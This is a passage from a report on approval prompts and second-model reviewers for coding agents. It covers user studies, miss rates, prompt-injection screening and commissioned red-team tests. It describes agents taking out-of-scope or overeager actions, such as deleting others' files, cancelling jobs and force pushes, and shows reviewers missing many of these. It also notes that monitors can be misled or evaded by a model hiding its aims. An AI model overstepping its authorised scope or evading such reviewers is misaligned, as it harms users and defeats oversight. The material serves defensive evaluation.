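Wu, Wermke and colleagues examined whether people who check an agent's code carefully are equally careful about its actions in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (November 2026). They surveyed developers in August and September and kept 203 of 583 responses after removing duplicates, bots and people who answered too quickly. The respondents lived in 25 countries, though nearly two-thirds were in the United States, and 79.2% used Claude Code.

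Overall, 64% of respondents said that they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share who did so was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected services (36%). Among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

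Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The survey can't show whether people learned of the incidents before or after their habits formed.

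Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they didn't add safeguards to compensate. Only 20% of respondents kept or checked a log of the agent's actions, so many of the others could miss an unsafe action that left no trace in the code.

Approving a prompt without close review can be reasonable, as Wu and colleagues note. A developer who has seen `npm test` fifty times has little reason to study it again. They also didn't ask whether respondents had allow rules, which would affect which prompts they saw. Their finding is about reported habits and doesn't include a count of dangerous approvals. Even so, it suggests that a team can't assume its best code reviewers are also careful with prompts.

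### Letting users write the rules

People who tire of deciding one action at a time might do better by deciding in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overeager, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

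One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all the overeager ones, to the user for approval. People in a third group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data. The share of overeager actions stopped in the third group comes from Yan's counts.

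| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overeager actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules stopped the fewest overeager actions. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference between them and the group that had to approve every action was still statistically significant, but the difference between them and the group with the model was not. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

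The main reason is that people rarely used the rules to make decisions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the overeager actions in those prompts. Of the 148 overeager actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is less clear why this group approved so many actions. People who strongly objected to a kind of action could choose "never", which left the more acceptable actions for the prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because even with the actions blocked by rules counted in the total, 60% of overeager actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% when people had to approve each action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study didn't test this.

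Participants' earlier preferences did not reliably predict their decisions either. Before the task, they had answered "never" to some actions that later appeared as prompts, yet they approved 24 of those 56 prompts. Participants in all three groups also reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling was a poor measure of protection.

The participants were not developers, the day was simulated, and nothing they approved had real consequences. Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rule-writing group, though the result was similar without them. The four categories were very broad. A developer can write a much narrower rule for a coding agent, such as one that blocks pushes to main, and may find it easier to commit to. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until a prompt appears, when the developer may be busy or tired.

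### Commands, diffs and plans

In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of the overeager ones. People in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but the studies differ in too many ways to compare directly. Yan's session had only 18 prompts, and more than a third of them were for overeager actions, so refusing was a normal part of the task. The prompts also described each action in plain language, including details such as the recipient or the amount of money, so people didn't need technical knowledge to judge whether they wanted, for example, a $25 lounge pass.

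Coding agents ask for approval in several forms, which give the user different things to judge.

| The prompt shows | The user can judge | The user may not see |
|---|---|---|
| A raw command | Which program will run and which files it names | What a script contains, where a folder link leads, or whether the effect is reversible |
| A diff, which lists the lines an edit adds and removes | Whether the edit is correct and belongs to the task | What the code will do when it runs |
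| A plan | Whether the approach is one the user wants | The exact commands, or a later change of approach |

A raw command takes the most effort to review because the user has to predict its effects, often while thinking about something else. This was the problem with the 31 uninformative prompts that Zhong and colleagues found among their 290 reports.

A diff is easier because it shows the proposed change itself. The shop's developer could see that the agent had replaced the 48-hour sum in `delivery.js` and left the payment code alone. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. People who read diffs may instead be more careful in general, although careful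 code review overall was not associated with a lower likelihood of these approvals.

Users are well placed to judge a plan, and changing it at that stage takes little work. That may explain why they reject so many plans.

Better prompts could include information that a command leaves out. Salerno and colleagues propose showing whether and how the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. Wu and colleagues suggest a preview of the files and services an action would affect. They present this as a hypothesis to test, because a preview could make people more confident without improving their decisions.

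### What an answer commits the user to

A prompt's wording also determines what the user agrees to. In *Run mode not respected*, a Cursor forum post about a version from June 2026, Paul_Boudreaux complained that a prompt to run one command had a pre-ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review". The user had chosen Allowlist mode, in which Cursor asks before any command not on the user's list. Clicking Run without unticking the box changed the mode for later work as well, so the agent began to run other commands without asking.

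The forum reply called the box an "intentional nudge" to introduce the new mode. It accepted that pre-ticking the box and letting one approval change a global setting did not make consent clear enough, but pointed out that Auto-review still checks unknown or risky commands. Users could untick the box, a choice Cursor would remember, or turn off the suggestion.

A user who approves almost every prompt by habit is unlikely to notice a ticked box beside the button. Their click is weak evidence that they accept the command, and even weaker evidence that they want all future commands handled differently. This is a problem even though auto-review may well be safer than a tired person clicking Run. Claude Code's prompt for `npm test` avoids this particular problem by making the switch to auto mode a separate answer, which the user has to choose.

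The same doubt applies to software that learns from past approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may come from fatigue or a deadline, so a product shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. If the shop's developer approves ten installs in a row during a rushed evening, a rule that then allows all installs automatically would still apply when the developer has time to review them.

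Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had meant to set. Users often want an agent to look for an alternative after a refusal, but a plain "no" to one date library could mean "not that library" or "no new libraries at all". Salerno and colleagues recommend giving users a way to rule out a whole approach. In Claude Code, users can partly do this by adding a comment to the refusal, as long as the model follows it.

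### The case for keeping prompts

The evidence against frequent prompts is fairly strong, but it doesn't show that people should stop making these decisions. Wang and colleagues argue that a model can't answer some questions from anything it can read. Whether it is safe to delete a folder of old orders may depend on a conversation between the shop's owner and an accountant. Even a better model can't recover a fact that nobody has written down, but it can prompt the user for it.

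Wang and colleagues also argue that it is more reliable for users to state their intentions than for a model to infer them. Anthropic's experience with its own reviewer supports this. In most of the misses Anthropic examined for its March report, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Asking the user directly about the history would have established whether they agreed, provided they read the question.

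Some people also want to control each action, even when it slows them down. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to answer each time. Someone working on a customer's live system may have to account for every change, and approval prompts let them stop a change before it happens. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

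Prompts may also help people learn how an agent works. Practitioners in the interviews said they understood agents mainly by watching them work, and one found it hard to follow the work from the final result alone. A new user who approves each step for a week will see which commands the agent tends to run and where it goes wrong. This would fit Anthropic's finding that people start with manual approval and relax it later. But none of these studies tested whether prompts teach people anything, and a log or a list of changes might teach them with fewer interruptions.

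None of these arguments requires a prompt for every test run. Wu and colleagues asked developers when they wanted an agent to stop and check with them. 65% said for changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% said when instructions were ambiguous. In both cases the user probably knows something the agent doesn't, and both come up far less often than runs of `npm test`.

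## Approval by a second model

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and VS Code can pass most approval decisions to a model reviewer, so the user seldom sees a prompt. The reviewers differ in which actions they check and how much they can read.

### What the reviewer receives

The table draws on Anthropic's and Cursor's documentation as of November 2026, and on two undated guides, OpenAI's *Auto-review* and Microsoft's approvals guide.

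| Product and mode | Actions that go to the reviewer | What the reviewer can read | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Most shell commands and network requests; not file reads or ordinary edits in the working folder | The user's messages, CLAUDE.md, and the agent's tool calls except read-only lookups | The agent looks for another way; prompts return after repeated blocks |
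| Codex, Auto-review | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and calls to connected tools that need approval | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their output, and sometimes files it looks up | The agent must find a safer way or ask the user |
| Cursor, Auto-review | Shell commands that can't run in the sandbox, and other calls not on the allowlist | The proposed call, and files it looks up on the user's machine | The agent can try another way; if it still wants the action, the user gets a prompt |
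| VS Code, Assisted permissions | Every tool call | Not described | The user gets a prompt |

In the web shop, Claude Code's reviewer would check the install but not the reading or editing of `delivery.js`. By then it would have the request "fix the failing test", the test commands, and the edit that calls the date library, but not the error message about the missing library. Codex's reviewer would check only the install, because the other calls stay inside the sandbox. It would probably have the error message as well.

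Anthropic leaves tool output out of the reviewer's input because planted instructions arrive through it. It also leaves out the agent's own messages, which might contain arguments for a bad action. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer did worse on a set of real overeager actions. A reviewer given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

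Without tool output, the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up. Claude Code now supplies some of this missing information. For example, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the harness runs `git status` and gives the reviewer the result.

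Each review delays the action, so speed matters. Cursor uses small models, with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the first choice. Claude Code sends its review requests to Claude Sonnet 5 by default, in two stages. The first stage outputs only yes or no, and Anthropic instructs it to block when in doubt. If the first stage would block the action, the second stage reasons about the same text before deciding.

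### How the user's words count

By default, Anthropic's reviewer blocks a long list of actions. Some blocks are hard, such as the one on sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and nothing the user types can lift them. Others are soft, and the user can lift them by asking for the exact action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push (which overwrites a branch's history on the server), but "force-push this branch" does. An approval normally covers one action.

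The user can also add a limit by typing, for example, "don't push", and the reviewer then blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. The reviewer looks for such limits in the conversation at every check, so a limit can be lost if compaction removes the message that set it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must always apply.

In auto mode, both the coding agent and the reviewer read CLAUDE.md. If the file contains a line such as "never push directly to main", a direct push to main runs only if both models go against that line. A project's settings files, however, can't add exceptions for the reviewer, because anyone able to change the repository could then write their own exceptions.

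### Screening what the agent reads

Auto mode also screens tool output. A program on Anthropic's servers, which the company calls a probe, scans files, web pages and command output before the agent's model receives them. If some text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the agent still receives it, but the probe adds a warning to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request.

The probe and the reviewer protect against prompt injection at different points. If planted text gets past the probe and misleads the agent, the reviewer still checks the resulting action against the user's request, without that text in its input. Anthropic argues that getting past both is much harder than getting past either one, but its March 2026 report has no separate figures for the probe.

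Auto mode checks subagents at three stages. It reviews the task description before a subagent starts, because the subagent would otherwise treat the main agent's instruction as the user's own. It reviews each action as the subagent works, then reviews all the work at the end in case something the subagent read misled it. If the final review finds a problem, the main agent still gets the subagent's report, with a security warning at the top.

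### When the reviewer refuses

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the session continues and the agent receives the reason, usually the name of a rule. Anthropic instructs the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. The user can find the blocked action in a list and let the agent retry it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

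In March 2026, Claude Code ended a scripted run when it reached the limit. By November, the agent kept working after reaching the limit, but the blocked action still didn't run. If the reviewer gives no usable answer, for example because a check times out, Claude Code blocks the action.

Codex stops the current turn when the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or ten of the last 50 it reviewed. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals in OpenAI's internal use.

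### Anthropic's results from March 2026

Anthropic tested the reviewer on real work by its own employees and found a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls. The reviewer missed nine of 52 overeager actions (17%). An employee had refused each of the 52 actions, or someone had flagged it afterwards.

The reviewer's true miss rate is uncertain because nine misses in only 52 cases give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The reviewer did better on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, missing 5.7%.

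Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 (an assumed number) are dangerous. At the main rates, the reviewer would block 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40 false alarms, and let through 17% of the 10 dangerous ones, or about 2 misses. The next table compares this with the results if Anthropic used only the first stage, which had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%.

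| | False alarms | Misses, on average |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | About 850 | 0.7 |
| Both stages | About 40 | 1.7 |

The second stage removes about 800 false alarms but lets through one more harmful action. About 40 of the 48 remaining blocks would still be false alarms, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones. A user reviewing the blocked actions will mostly find harmless ones, and may start approving retries by habit too.

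False alarms also add up over a session. At a rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one. In its August announcement, Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. The reviewer may be useful, but false alarms alone could produce a similar figure.

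In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer was wrong about the user's consent. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

### OpenAI's results from April 2026

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI illustrate Auto-review with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, users would have faced 720 prompts instead of 3. The proportions depend on the work and on how much the sandbox allows.

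OpenAI's traffic contained few dangerous actions, so the company measured safety with synthetic ones. The reviewer blocked 90.3% of the synthetic overeager actions. It blocked 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection cases in three categories, including leaked secrets, but 90.2% when the test also covered deleting and tampering with data. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed.

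The miss rates, 9.7% for OpenAI and 17% for Anthropic, don't show which reviewer is better. Anthropic's cases came from real sessions, while OpenAI's were artificial, and the difficulty of an artificial case depends on how it was written. The 9.7% is also within the uncertainty around Anthropic's figure.

The false-alarm figures are also hard to compare. OpenAI's reviewer refused 0.9% of a sample of user-approved requests to leave the sandbox. Anthropic's 0.4% covers tool calls in general, which are probably less risky. Users also approve nearly everything, so their approval is weak evidence that an action was harmless, and some of the 0.9% may have been correct refusals. A fair comparison would test both reviewers on the same actions, with the same labels for which ones are dangerous.

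### Comparisons with manual approval

A reviewer model with a 17% miss rate could still be safer than a tired user. The experiment with 1,053 testers and Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions both suggest this. In Anthropic's comparison, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%), and the gap appeared at every severity level tested.

The people in the two groups may have differed from the start. Auto mode was still optional when these sessions took place, and a developer who worked on live databases might have kept manual approval because a mistake could do serious damage. Those sessions would then have a higher risk of serious harm, whether a person or a model approved the actions.

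Flagging alone could also create a gap between the modes. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 sessions in each mode contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all five. If they flag a total of 79 manual sessions and 208 auto sessions out of every 1,000, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto, although the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The result agrees with the tester experiment, but it can't establish that the reviewer caused the difference.

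Anthropic also reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who used auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests. Some increase is plausible, because an agent that doesn't wait for approval can finish more work. But the heaviest users of Claude Code probably had the most reason to adopt auto mode, and they may already have been producing more pull requests. The announcement doesn't include a before-and-after comparison of the same people, or any measure of the additional pull requests' quality.

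### Two commissioned tests

Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model, and withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

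| Models | Successful attacks with prompts and reviewer off | Successful attacks with the reviewer on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing left to stop, so the test provides little evidence of what the reviewer or the probe adds. Measuring that would require stronger attacks or a more vulnerable model.

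GPT-5.6 Sol fell for more of the attacks, and successful attacks against it dropped from 137 to 42 with Auto-review on. The reviewer doesn't account for the whole drop, because the baseline was Codex's Full Access mode, which also removes the sandbox. The comparison between the two companies also calls for some caution, because both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

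Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's reviewer more directly by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context about the project. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. On this set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic says that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, where actions are rarely so malicious.

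### The makers' warnings

Anthropic's documentation says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. Cursor and Microsoft warn that their reviewers make mistakes, but neither company's guide gives an error rate.

OpenAI reports that human testers and automated tools found cases in which Auto-review could be misled into approving a command. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI is working on these cases but doesn't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. They also warn against relying on Auto-review to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims, partly because it never checks what happens inside the sandbox.

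### Independent tests on ambiguous requests

Two academic studies have tested reviewers on requests that leave some doubt about what the user wants, and found much higher miss rates. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 maintenance requests such as cancelling old jobs or deleting stale branches. The permitted and forbidden targets often have similar names. In April 2026 they ran Claude Code in auto mode on these requests, with Sonnet 4.6 as the agent.

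The agent attempted 142 actions that went beyond the request, and 115 of them (81.0%) ran. Of the 142, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. The reviewer received the other 91 and allowed 64, a miss rate of 70.3%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it received, a false-alarm rate of 31.9%. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode, only slightly more than the 38 it completed safely with no permission checks.

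Anthropic exempts edits in the project folder from review because users can check them through version control. This works for ordinary source code, but some files in AmPermBench recorded running jobs or stored data, so editing them had the same effect as running a command. As of November 2026, Claude Code still allowed most such edits without review. The reviewing model's miss rate therefore reflects only part of the risk. The same is true of Codex, where most actions stay inside the sandbox and are not reviewed.

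Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their rates with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's cases arose by accident in ordinary work, while AmPermBench is designed to test the boundary of what the user authorised. The benchmark's jobs and services were simulated, and a language model labelled the actions. A human reviewer checked 50 of the actions and agreed with the model on 44.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer models and three products: Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The reviewers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (54%), 78 of 84 in Codex (93%) and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%). They blocked authorised actions about as often as out-of-scope ones, so the study found no significant evidence that the reviewers could distinguish between them.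 These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions.

The reviewers often lacked the information they needed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. One request, for example, was to delete old files for a range of tickets, but the answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating such limits and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

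| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The rates for the original requests differ from the first run because a reviewer doesn't always give the same answer twice. In three rounds on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16. Stating the limits changed the rates much more than this variation did.

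Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not reliably help. Misses rose slightly in Codex and Qwen Code. In Claude Code, they fell from 10 to 1 when Opus 5.5 replaced Sonnet 5. This happened only because Opus 5.5 refused to answer in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. On another set of 224 authorised actions, the switch raised false alarms from 23 to 134.

Yang and colleagues also tested Anthropic's decision to withhold tool output, using nine models and a common procedure. Adding the output raised the average miss rate from 58% to 62% with the original requests, but cut it from 9% to 2% when the limits were stated. For example, a command to cancel a numbered job doesn't show who owns the job, so the reviewer may need the earlier list of jobs to apply a rule about ownership. The study did not include planted text in the reviewers' input, so it doesn't measure how much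 protection Anthropic gains by withholding output.

Some of Codex's remaining misses had a different cause. Its reviewer separately rates how well the user authorised an action and how much harm the action could do. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. In one run with the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions it had rated poorly authorised and medium-risk, nearly always on the grounds that they were small in scale or could be reversed.

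An approval can reasonably count as a miss even when nobody had stated the rule, because the person who typed the request would probably know whose files they meant and could have refused at an approval prompt if they had read it. When a model handles approvals instead, that person no longer makes the decision, so the model has to be given the same information some other way.

Stating the limits also improved the agents' own behaviour. When the three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the additional sentences, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a user's own wording may not be. Yang and colleagues mention another experiment that clarified only the terms for different environments.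 In that experiment, 40–49% of the runs that changed anything still affected the wrong targets.

For the shop, a request to "delete the old test orders, but only mine and only in the test database" would give both models a limit to apply. Yang and colleagues also recommend asking the user when the scope is uncertain, though they didn't measure how many questions this would take. By default, auto mode instead nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or a saved set of instructions relies on such questions.
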